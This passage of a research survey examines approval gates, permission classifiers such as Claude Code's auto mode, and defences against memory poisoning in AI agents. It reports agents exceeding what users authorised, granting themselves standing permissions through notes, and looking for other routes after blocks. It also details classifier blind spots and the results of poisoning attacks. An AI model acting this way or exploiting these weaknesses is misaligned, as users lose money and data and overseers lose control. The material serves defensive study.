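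The case for fewer approval gates is strong where a reliable rule or a sandbox can take over the routine decisions. For actions that can be undone, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action runs unless the user has cancelled it. Yan also suggests that a system could detect repeated approvals, such as for messages to one recipient, and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit or a deadline rather than a preference. The user therefore has to consider the proposed rule before confirming it.

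**Approval of plans.** A plan can show the clerk the change of bank details and the payment together, while separate requests show them one at a time. But approving a plan protects the company only if something makes the agent follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as an accurate guide to what the agent would do. A policy engine could enforce the approved order of steps, much as Sapien enforces its own policies, and request approval again when the agent needs to depart from that order.

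Plans also go out of date as the agent learns more. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirming at selected points during a task with confirming once at the end. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred confirming during the task, which also reduced total time, most of all when the agent made a mistake early. The results concern convenience and ordinary errors, so they don't show whether people would catch an attack.

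**Showing effects and reversibility.** Salerno and colleagues recommend that a request state whether anyone can undo the action and how. This would help with commands like the setup script, whose text reveals almost nothing. But Yan's results suggest that clear information doesn't make people look for problems, though it helps those who do. The participants saw the recipient, the amount or the data involved in plain language, and those who decided on every action still approved 40% of the overreach.

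Mitchell and colleagues suggest an additional reviewer for consequential actions, and recommend that the person who approves should not be someone who benefits from the approval. The gain from repeating the same review is modest. Working independently, two people who each catch 17% of dangerous actions together catch 31%, and two who each catch 5% together catch about 10%. The second person may also relax because the first has already looked. A second approver adds more by doing a different check. For example, when a supplier asks to change its bank account, one clerk could read the request while another phones the supplier on the number already on file.

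**Planted errors.** Mitchell and colleagues also propose inserting known mistakes to see whether reviewers catch them, which is essentially what Anthropic did to its testers. An accounts department could occasionally send its clerks a harmless request to pay an invented account. This would directly measure how well the approval step catches errors. After a run of misses, the department could give clerks a break, change their duties or redesign the request. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could turn the results into a performance score. If that happened, clerks might learn to recognize the tests instead of detecting fraud.

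## Can a model do the approving?

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model gives most of the approvals that people used to give. The mode includes the classifier that caught far more planted commands than Anthropic's paid testers did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains the design and gives its error rates at launch.

### What the classifier receives

Many of an agent's actions never reach the classifier. Tools that only read or search run without review, and so does anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule, though auto mode sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command. The agent may also edit files inside the project folder without review, because developers can inspect and reverse those edits through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

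The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness removes the agent's explanations and tool results.

An agent could use its explanation to mislead the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed to a deletion. Without the explanation, the classifier has to judge the action itself, but it cannot catch an agent whose actions look harmless and whose reasoning reveals a harmful aim. Anthropic considers monitoring the agent's reasoning a separate, complementary safeguard.

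Prompt injections enter through tool results, so a classifier that never reads those results can't be misled by a forged email. But it also can't check where the agent got the details of a proposed action. If a user types "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. It would see the invoice agent's payment to account 7305, but not the supplier's record or the email that changed it.

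When Anthropic added the explanations and tool results, the classifier became worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages along with the explanations and tool results, the classifier missed less but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. By August 2026 Anthropic had started giving the classifier a few selected facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

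When the classifier blocks a call, the harness gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Two stages and their errors

A quick filter first checks each call that reaches the classifier. It outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic measured both arrangements on three sets of actions. It uses "overeager" for a form of overreach in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help.

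| Test set | Error | Quick filter alone | Filter, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Safe call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous call missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous call missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only what the filter has flagged. It can clear a false alarm but can't catch anything the filter missed, so adding it can only raise the miss rate. The reason for accepting this is that the filter alone blocks too many safe calls. In a session with 200 calls like those in the first test set, it would block about 17, close to the limit at which the user has to take over. With both stages, the expected number is below one.

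The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, and with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to shared code), and the agent tries to force-push, which overwrites the published history. The classifier identifies the force-push as dangerous but accepts the request as permission for it, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. It can make the same mistake when the user has approved a similar action earlier.

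A person reviewing the same command knows what they meant by "clean up", but the classifier has only the words. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but no version did more good than harm. According to Anthropic, a later change means the classifier should now never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Further changes cut the share of artificial attacks the classifier missed from 12% to 7% in adversarial tests by the safety company Apollo Research.

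### Evidence from real sessions

The main evidence from ordinary use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, which found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison covers only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was graded 7 or higher, such as deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

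Users chose between the two modes rather than being assigned one at random, and one likely reason for their choices could produce the gap by itself. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally used manual approval for the sessions in which a mistake could score 7 or more. Other differences may make auto mode look worse, since people tend to use it for longer tasks, which give the agent more chances to do harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were in each group or how often each mode led to a flag, so the figures don't show how common serious harm is across all sessions.

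Anthropic went ahead with the rollout on the basis of this evidence and the tester study. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans. The current documentation, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, extends that default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on all plans from version 2.1.283. That version was already out on September 28, when Aleinikov (2026) described it in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again for individual and Team plans. Administrators can switch it off, and the documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

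### Deliberately ambiguous requests

An outside test produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or remove old branches of code. Some name a single target, while others mention only "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers. An answer key lists what the agent may change and what it must leave alone, such as a colleague's job with the same ticket number.

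Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 142 actions outside the permitted targets, and auto mode let 115 of them through (81%). Of those 115, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode's classifier does not review. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unpermitted actions it reviewed (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 permitted ones (32%). With auto mode, the agent completed 33% of the tasks safely, little more than the 30% it completed safely with no permission checks.

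The miss rate is so much higher than Anthropic's 17% mainly because the two tests contain different cases. Anthropic tested 52 actions that somebody had already thought went too far. AmPermBench puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side and words the requests so that the two are easy to confuse. It also counts the project edits. Neither figure is an estimate of how often auto mode fails in everyday work, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge about theirs.

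Many of the actions that AmPermBench counts as forbidden also broke rules that appeared only in its answer key. For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark's requests in November on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, each of which has a model that approves actions. The three agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 of which broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result. One user asked an agent to delete old files from a range of tickets without saying whose, and the checking model approved deleting a colleague's files.

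Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the permitted environment, owner and project to each request and resubmitted the same actions.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
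| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas auto mode's reasoning stage reduced one and increased the other. A stronger checking model did not make up for the missing limits. It did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code, and for Claude Code it refused to answer at the reasoning stage, which the product treats as a block.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. The agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated and proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. But the statements came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. A real user would have to know the limits and remember to write them down. Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken statements.

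Yang and colleagues also measured how hiding tool results affects what checking models miss. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner appears in an earlier result. A set of checking models that were told the limits missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations when the results were hidden and 4% when they were included. The researchers planted no hostile text in those results, so the test does not measure how well hiding them protects against such text. A harness might get much of both benefits by looking up the job's owner itself and passing only that to the checking model.

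### Decision models

A decision model answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of generating text, which makes it fast and cheap to run. *Think Before You Act* (October 2026) places one before consequential tool calls in simulated customer service.

1. Before the agent starts work, a language model converts the company's policy into yes-or-no questions and pieces of code for each tool that changes a record.
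2. When the agent proposes such a call, the code checks facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts.
3. The decision model answers questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation. An answer counts as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.
4. If the call fails, the harness discards it and tells the agent what was wrong, and the agent tries again.

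After two rejections, the agent's next proposal runs without a check. This design corrects mistakes but doesn't enforce rules, so a company using it for payments would need the process to end with a refusal or a referral to a clerk instead.

The study ran 50 airline tasks once each, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Without the gate, the agent completed 50% of the tasks. It completed 57% with the decision model's questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. Most of the gain came from ordinary code, and the difference between 68% and 72% is only two tasks. Sending every call back once, whether or not it was wrong, did not help GPT-4.1, but it helped another agent model as much as the full gate did.

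On telecom support tasks, all eight agents improved, but the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. In a sample of 101 incorrect calls, the questions missed 42, because they covered the company's policy but not what the customer had asked for.

How the company words its rules also matters. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 22 decision models on artificial tool calls that language models had written and labelled. When each rule was a one-sentence definition, one of the models, Jev 1.14, caught 89% of the hazards and interrupted 31% of harmless actions. After Beno added examples of what each rule did and did not cover, it caught 98% of the hazards and interrupted 5% of harmless actions. It typically answered in about an eighth of a second and cost $0.46 per thousand requests. Beno's company sells a gate of this kind, and the study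 does not establish how the models cope with deliberate attacks.

### Fixed rules, a judging model, or both

Fixed rules give the same answer every time, but a judging model can give different answers about the same action, as MetaPermit's repeated tests showed. The products that Yang and colleagues tested have the same problem. In three passes over the same 24 out-of-scope actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, then 10, then 16. A model can also mistake an instruction like "clean up" for consent, which a fixed rule can't do. Fixed rules are also easier to audit, because an auditor can read a rule and work out what it would have done last month, but can't do that with a model's verdict.

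A judging model may judge that an action lacks permission and still approve it. Codex's checker rates both the user's authorisation and the risk. In one run with the limits stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. A line of code that blocked every action with a low authorisation rating would have stopped those 16.

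The argument for using a model is that nobody can write rules in advance for every script a coding agent might produce, and a rule strict enough to cover them all would stop most of the work. A model can assess what a command would do, however the agent words it. It can also compare an action with the user's request, imperfectly but for far more actions than people could review.

Rules and a model work well together if the model cannot overrule the rules. In Claude Code, deny rules apply in every mode, and "ask" rules still prompt the user in auto mode. In Beno's gate, the model scores each action and fixed code makes the decision. Sapien limits its model to narrow questions within a fixed policy. These arrangements still have the false alarms of both parts, because an action has to pass both the rules and the model.

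The invoice agent's fixed rules already cover unconfirmed accounts, payment amounts and changes of bank details. A model could also check whether the clerk's request covers the proposed payment. If it wrongly approves one, the money still goes to a confirmed supplier and the amount stays under the cap. If the agent tries something the rules don't mention, such as creating a new supplier called "Harlow Paper Ltd", the model might detect that nobody asked for it. The model should not confirm the new bank details, because the clerk's messages and the agent's tool calls can't show whether the account is genuine, and finding out takes a phone call to Harlow Paper.

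## What may an agent remember, and who decides?

Suppose the clerk phones Harlow Paper and learns that it has changed banks. The invoice agent pays the invoice and writes itself a note: "This supplier's changes need no check." The clerk confirmed only one change, but the note covers every later change that Harlow Paper, or someone posing as it, asks for. When another email with new bank details arrives in the spring, the agent reads its note and updates the record without asking anyone.

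The note works as a permission that nobody granted. The damage it can do depends on where the company checks payments. A policy engine that blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts doesn't read the agent's notes, so the note can't weaken it. An instruction in the prompt offers much less protection, because the note enters the same context and can lead the model to treat the instruction as no longer applicable.

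Researchers have focused more on helping agents remember than on controlling what they remember. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 papers, concluded that the field "concentrates more heavily on accumulating and retrieving state" than on governing it or giving it up (quoted in Bronsdon, 2026, *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*).

### What an agent keeps

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into facts, records of past tasks, and procedures. Many agents also have instruction files, which people usually write and the harness loads at the start of a session.

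| Kind of memory | Example for the invoice agent | Effect on later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stored fact | "Harlow Paper's account ends in 2218" | Supplies a detail for an action |
| Summary of a past session | "Paid three suppliers; one payment bounced because the account had closed" | Serves as a precedent |
| Instruction file | "Send confirmations on the day of payment" | Applies to every session |
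| Learned procedure | The steps for settling an overdue invoice | Sets which actions the agent takes, and in what order |

Dash and colleagues regard procedures as a more serious target than facts, because a wrong fact can spoil the tasks that need it, but an agent repeats the mistake in a wrong procedure every time it follows it. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared attacks on session context, memory and reusable skills, and likewise found skills the most vulnerable overall.

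An item of memory has a life of five stages: an agent writes it, keeps it, retrieves it in a later task, acts on it and, perhaps, deletes it. Dash and colleagues identify four ways in which the first stage happens:

- Some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as given.
- A standing instruction in the prompt asks the agent to store whatever seems useful, and the model judges what qualifies.
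- A session ends or grows too long, and the model condenses it into memory.
- The agent completes a task and turns the steps into a reusable procedure.

In the last three, the model decides what to store, so an agent can build up a large memory without its user asking it to remember anything. Agents also differ in how they retrieve memories. Hermes, an open-source agent, puts its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), current agents tend to keep every interaction, often with no deletion at all.

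A memory most easily gains authority it never had when an agent condenses it. One session may contain the clerk's request, a forged email and the agent's own guess. If the summary reads "Harlow Paper's account ends in 7305", nobody can tell which of the three it came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this laundering, because the suspicious wording and the source disappear while the content that triggers an action survives. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) presents a test for the problem, built from 50 base histories. Under its rules, a direct statement from the user can authorise an action, but the agent's own statements and tool results cannot. The test gives an agent the same memory with and without its source, which isolates the effect of losing the source.

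### Harm without an attacker

Facts go out of date, and an agent that relies on old memories can do worse than one with no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated streams of tasks in which the right answer changed partway through. After a complete reversal, agents whose memory only added new items succeeded in 21% of tasks, compared with 31% for agents with no memory and 95% for agents whose memory retired contradicted items. The simulations used fixed programs in place of language models, and a real model might notice that two notes conflict, so these figures don't predict how often an office agent would go wrong.

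An approval can also remain in force after the reason for it has gone. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how eight production coding agents store their users' approvals. Four turn an approval into a rule that later actions can match. OpenCode stores the exact command, Codex the beginning of the command, Gemini CLI only the program that the command runs, and Goose only the name of the tool. A rule that records less detail permits more actions, so a Goose user who approves one call to a tool may have approved every later call to it.

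Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran the same attacks with and without approvals that users had legitimately given in earlier tasks. In 55 test cases on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, the old approvals raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 25 percentage points. An attacker supplied the final step in these tests, but the excess permission had built up through ordinary work. *What a remembered yes remembers* (2026), a blog post about Hermes, describes a case, found in a code review, in which a user's approval to run a script later covered a write to the file that sets what the agent may do without asking.

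The harness acts on a stored approval directly, without asking for permission again, whereas the invoice agent's note can only influence the model. A company that reviews its agent's notes should therefore review its stored approvals too.

Memory can also carry one person's information into another person's task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group's agent that learns one scientist's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and writes them into a shared playbook. A colleague later asks what the group is working on, and the agent's answer reveals the first scientist's unpublished research direction. An accounting firm that used one invoice agent for several clients would similarly risk revealing to one client the prices another pays.

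### What the poisoning studies measured

Memory poisoning deliberately exploits the same weaknesses. An ordinary prompt injection has to be in the agent's context each time it takes effect, but an attacker has to write to the agent's memory successfully only once. Three studies from 2026 measured different parts of the problem.

Dash and colleagues first identified nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of who said what. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to store and let the model condense a session without regard to its sources. The other five are in the surrounding system, which, for example, does not check a new memory or procedure before the agent saves it.

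Dash and colleagues then built MPBench, a collection of 3,240 attacks in six classes. Attacks in two classes tell the agent to store something, either outright or if a condition is met. The other four classes use repetition, false facts, invented records of past successes, and tampered procedures. They ran the attacks on OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. They checked whether the content had entered memory and then, in a new session, whether it affected the agent's response.

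| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that entered memory | 34% | 67% |
| Stored items that affected a later session | 17% | 65% |
| False facts that entered memory | 8% | 65% |

Multiplying the first two rates within each class and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents used the same model, so the gap comes from their design. Hermes stores more freely, condenses sooner and loads what it has stored into every session, all of which is meant to make it better at long tasks. The exact rates may not apply to other models, and in the email and web page tests the agent received a labelled block of text instead of fetching the content with a tool.

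MPBench also shows that filters for prompt injection are a poor substitute for memory controls. The best of four filters caught 84% of the attacks that left recognisable signs in the text, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary information. Dash and colleagues retrained or adapted three of the filters for memory poisoning, but each still missed more than half of the second kind. A false statement of a supplier's account number looks like a true one, so a filter that checks only the text has little basis for telling them apart.

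*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) kept the attacks similar and varied the memory system. Its benchmark has 155 multi-session trajectories, each a series of tasks that share one memory. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, received one poisoned tool result and then continued with ordinary work. The table covers the 93 trajectories that stayed within one kind of work, such as banking. Its last column shows the results when a language model had refined the attack against that memory system.

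| Memory system | Poison entered memory | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks it affected | Later tasks affected by refined attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

Four of the systems stored the poison almost every time, and they differed mainly in what happened after that. Graphiti, for example, keeps a full record of each session but retrieves short facts extracted from it. In one run that Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues inspected, the extracted facts did not include the poison. This protection was accidental, and a useful instruction could presumably be lost in the same way. Letta's results show how unstable such protection can be. Refined attacks affected 46% of its later tasks, more than in any other system. Yet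 when the researchers mixed several kinds of work and first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary sessions, the poison affected none of Letta's later tasks. To find out how exposed its agent is, an organisation has to test it with a realistic amount of history.

In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent can recognise a harmful memory when writing it. Their 1,227 cases fall into three groups. In the first, a single item is harmful on its face. In the second, several items are harmless alone but harmful together. For example, one note might say that a supplier has a second account, another that payments to that account clear faster, and a third might give the account number. In the third group, a single item has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the month-end report. The table shows how often the poisoned memories produced the attacker's answer,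 averaged over ten models.

| Defence | One harmful item | Items harmful only together | Dormant item | Correct answers with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check at writing | 5% | 23% | 28% | 93.7% |
| Judging model at writing | 12% | 22% | 19% | 93.8% |
| Weighting by source at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94.0% |
| Checks at writing and retrieval combined | 4% | 12% | 14% | 93.8% |

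The consistency check nearly eliminated the harm from single items. It also more than halved the harm from the other two groups, but about a quarter of those attacks still worked because the check examined each item before the companion items or the triggering situation existed. Once an agent had retrieved all the pieces of a combined attack, they caused the wrong answer 84% of the time. Larger models were no safer. Without a defence, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer in 67% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 61%, though both models are now old.

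### Who may write, and what gets in

The simplest control is to limit what the agent may store. MPBench supports this, since OpenClaw was stricter about what it stored and so kept out most of the false facts that Hermes accepted. Gao and colleagues also found that poison did more harm when it arrived through tools or other agents than through the user's own messages. A company could therefore let the agent store what the clerk tells it but require approval before it stores anything from an email.

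The best rule for the invoice agent is to keep no bank details in its notes. The accounts system already holds them and shows whether a clerk has confirmed them, so barring the agent from keeping a second copy hardly makes it less useful. Such limits would hamper a general assistant more, because much of the information it needs, such as a changed meeting time, arrives by email.

Another approach is to score each item before storing it. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents A-MAC, which adds up five weighted scores: how useful the item is likely to be, how well the conversation supports it, how much it differs from what is already stored, how recent it is, and what type of information it contains. The agent stores the item if the total reaches a threshold. In a test on conversations that people had labelled, A-MAC stored 97% of the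 items worth keeping, but only 42% of what it stored was worth keeping. The type of information mattered most, because preferences and facts about identity stay useful for longer than passing moods.

A-MAC filters out clutter, but its scores offer little protection against an attacker. It scores an item's support by comparing the item's wording with the conversation, so a note copied from a forged email would match its source perfectly. When Torres and colleagues tested A-MAC against planted items, it admitted 84% of them on average.

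Torres and colleagues wanted a filter that also considers security. They built 16 attack scenarios around an office assistant that handles email and calendars, and ran them on five memory designs with four models. Without a defence, 98% of the planted items entered memory and about 60% of the attacks changed what the agent did later. Their defence, AM-Sentry, offers three levels of strictness:

- At the first level, a model decides whether the item is likely to be useful.
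- At the second, the model scores the item's origin, trustworthiness, type and usefulness, and a formula makes the decision.
- At the third, the model completes a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the item could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories. A low score for safety leads to immediate rejection. A second model then looks for signs that someone has manipulated the first.

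The second level's formula shows how much depends on the categories. An item gets in if it passes both of these tests:

0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × trust > 0.4

type × (1 − origin) < 0.6

An instruction has a type score of 1, and a fact has a type score of 0. The origin score is 1 for the user, 0.5 for a client's email and 0.2 for an untrusted email. Suppose an untrusted email says that a supplier's changes need no check. Its risk is 1 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.8, so the agent rejects it. If the model scores Harlow Paper's address as it would a client's, the risk falls to 0.5 and the same instruction passes the second test. A false account number always passes the second test, because its type score of 0 makes its risk 0 whatever its origin. If the model rates the number as essential, the first test gives it at least 0.6, even with no trust. This level therefore gives some protection against hostile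 instructions, but hardly any against false facts.

| Policy | Planted items that entered memory |
|---|---|
| A-MAC | 84% on average |
| AM-Sentry, first level | 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 97% with GPT-5.4 mini |
| AM-Sentry, second level | At best about 70%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| AM-Sentry, third level | 15% on average with those three models, 77% with Llama 3.1 8B |

The strictest policy works well with a capable model but fails with a small one, so a company that runs a small model to save money should not rely on it. The policy made the agent only slightly less useful. In the memory design that Torres and colleagues describe most fully, the agent's answers were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched the correct ones, and with most models the scores fell by 0.01 to 0.04. But the memory covered only five simulated working days, and over a year the policy might reject many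 more facts that the agent needs. The attackers also didn't know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues acknowledge that better-informed attackers might get around it.

### Labels, separate stores and expiry

A provenance label records who supplied an item and what has happened to it since. The harness should write the label, because a model that misremembers an item's source would also mislabel the item. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* proposes keeping the label through every summary, under the rule that condensing a memory must never increase its authority. A gate then compares the label with the risk of the proposed action. The label on the note about Harlow Paper would show that the agent had inferred it from one phone call. The agent could use the note to help draft an email, but not to authorise a change of bank details.

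The evidence for labels depends on how the system uses them. Giving less weight to unreliable sources at retrieval reduced the harm from combined items in MemPoison from 52% to 17%, but barely affected the other two groups. A gate on actions should do better for payments, because it doesn't need to detect poisoned memories. The drawback is that someone has to confirm genuine information from outside before the agent can act on it. A correct label also doesn't show that a statement is true. A criminal who takes over Harlow Paper's real email account can send false statements that are correctly labelled "email from Harlow Paper".

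Keeping a separate memory for each client prevents one client's data from surfacing in another's task, provided that the harness chooses which memory to open. If the model searches a shared store and is only told to ignore other clients' notes, a mistake can still expose them. Separating memories by purpose also helps against poisoning. In MemoryDojo, poisoned memories from one kind of work affected other kinds of work in four of the five systems, though less often than they affected the same kind.

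Under strict separation, the agent has to relearn each lesson for every client. If it learns that a tax portal rejects a certain file format, all of the firm's clients could benefit. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents ShareMem, which shares reusable experience between users but keeps each user's preferences separate. The paper recommends consent and safeguards before deployment. Deciding what counts as reusable experience can be difficult. For example, the crystallographer's methods were useful to the whole group, but they also revealed the unpublished work.

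An expiry date is easy to enforce, but it treats a fact that never changes like one that changes weekly. TEPA instead files each item under a key, such as "Harlow Paper, contact address", and counts the later evidence for and against it. If an item has at least three recent outcomes and only one supports it, TEPA retires it, which means the agent no longer retrieves it but an archive keeps it for auditors. This works when the later evidence is honest. It could be dangerous for bank details, because a system that counts evidence without regard to its source would treat a forger's repeated emails as confirmation.

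Waiting for bad memories to fade is not safe. In MemoryDojo's longest runs, poisoned memories affected fewer tasks over time in four of the systems, but in Letta they still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

### Checks when a memory comes back

A check at retrieval can use the current task and all the relevant memories, so it can find problems that were not visible earlier. AM-Sentry includes an optional screen in which a model reviews each retrieved item and discards any that are irrelevant to the task, contradict trusted information, contain instructions from an untrusted source, or make unverifiable claims from outside sources.

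When the screen was combined with the strictest storage policy, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on average with each of the three stronger models, and 20% succeeded with Llama. The screen made up for much of what the small model had let into memory. Combining checks also helped in MemPoison, where the combined defence did better than any single check in all three groups and reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than one percentage point. This added protection requires at least one more model call whenever the agent consults its memory.

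Even with the combined defence, 14% of dormant items still worked. For consequential steps, the company still needs a rule that applies regardless of what the agent remembers, such as the one requiring a clerk to confirm each new account.

### Who approves what an agent learns

Learned procedures deserve human attention more than most memories do. Hermes can write a new procedure after finishing a task and use it next time without any inspection. Dash and colleagues found that 58% of the tampered procedures they tested entered its memory, and that 62% of the ones that entered affected a later session. They also warn that Hermes treats each run without an error as proof that the procedure works, so later revisions of a tampered procedure build on the bad step.

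A company can break this cycle by having the harness save new procedures as drafts that the agent cannot use until a person accepts them. O'Brien (2026), in *Who Governs What an Agent Learns?*, argues more broadly for mechanisms that bind an agent's agency to an approved model of the world. The person responsible for the payment process should review the invoice agent's drafts. The clerk may be the wrong choice, because a procedure that skips a phone call saves the clerk work.

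Reviewing procedures takes time, and the low catch rate in Anthropic's test of command approval suggests that reviewers may miss bad ones. But the conditions are better than in that test. An agent learns a new procedure far less often than it runs a command, the reviewer doesn't have to answer while a task waits, and each decision affects many future tasks. Whether people catch bad procedures under these conditions needs testing. A reviewer should at least see what has changed since the last accepted version, including any new recipient or skipped check. Without such reviews, small changes can add up until the agent no longer behaves as it did when the company approved it.

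Automatic trials can reduce the reviewer's work but not replace the reviewer. Before accepting a new item, one version of TEPA tests it on a task it should help, a task it might harm, and a task it should not affect. These trials would expose a procedure that doesn't work, but a procedure that pays an invoice correctly and also sends a copy to a stranger could pass unless someone had thought to test for the copy.

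### Undoing a bad memory

A company that discovers a poisoned or mistaken item may need to do more than delete it. In MemoryDojo, poison spread as the agent acted on it and wrote up the results. Depending on the memory system, 18% to 40% of the later sessions that retrieved poison retrieved a copy or a rewritten version, sometimes alongside the original. With the refined attacks, the range was 37% to 63%.

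The company can restore the whole memory to an earlier date, which removes the copies but also everything useful the agent has learned since. Or it can remove only what was derived from the bad item, which requires a record of where each item came from. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) calls for every item to have a history that leads back through any summaries and merges to the original write. *Always-On Agents* lists traceable rollback among five properties that a persistent agent should have, and reports that memory add-ons can fail to meet such requirements when they keep no explicit records of deletions and restorations. Neither method reverses a payment the agent has already made, so the history should also show which actions relied on the bad item. The company can then check those actions.

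### Erasing data and keeping a record

Suppose the invoice agent has noted, "Dana Reed in Harlow Paper's accounts office is on sick leave until June. Send confirmations to Sam Ortiz." In May it sends Ortiz a confirmation that contains details of another customer. The company needs the note to find out why. In July Reed learns of the note and asks the company to erase it.

In the European Union, Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep data that identifies a person only as long as its purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, including when the organisation no longer needs it for its original purpose. But Article 5 also requires the organisation to be able to show that it has followed the rules, and Article 17 allows it to keep data as far as a legal obligation or a legal claim makes this necessary.

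These exceptions cover specific needs, so they don't justify keeping an agent's entire memory in case a question comes up. Bookkeeping law probably requires the company to keep the record of its payment to Harlow Paper. If the leaked details lead to a claim, the company may also have grounds to keep the instruction to write to Ortiz. Keeping the information about Reed's sick leave is much harder to defend, because it is health data, which Article 9 protects more strictly, and it doesn't help explain the error.

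Erasing the note also takes more than deleting one line, because the text may survive in summaries, search indexes, backups and logged prompts. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* proposes a standard of "verified forgetting", under which an organisation names the stores and routes of access it has tested and states how much of the deleted content could still be recovered. The test needs a comparison from before the deletion, since failing to retrieve an item proves little if the agent could never retrieve it. The survey also requires that later deletions still apply after a backup is restored. Otherwise, a company that rolled back its agent's memory in August would also restore the note about Reed's sick leave. TEPA's archive has the same problem, because it still stores items that have been retired from retrieval.

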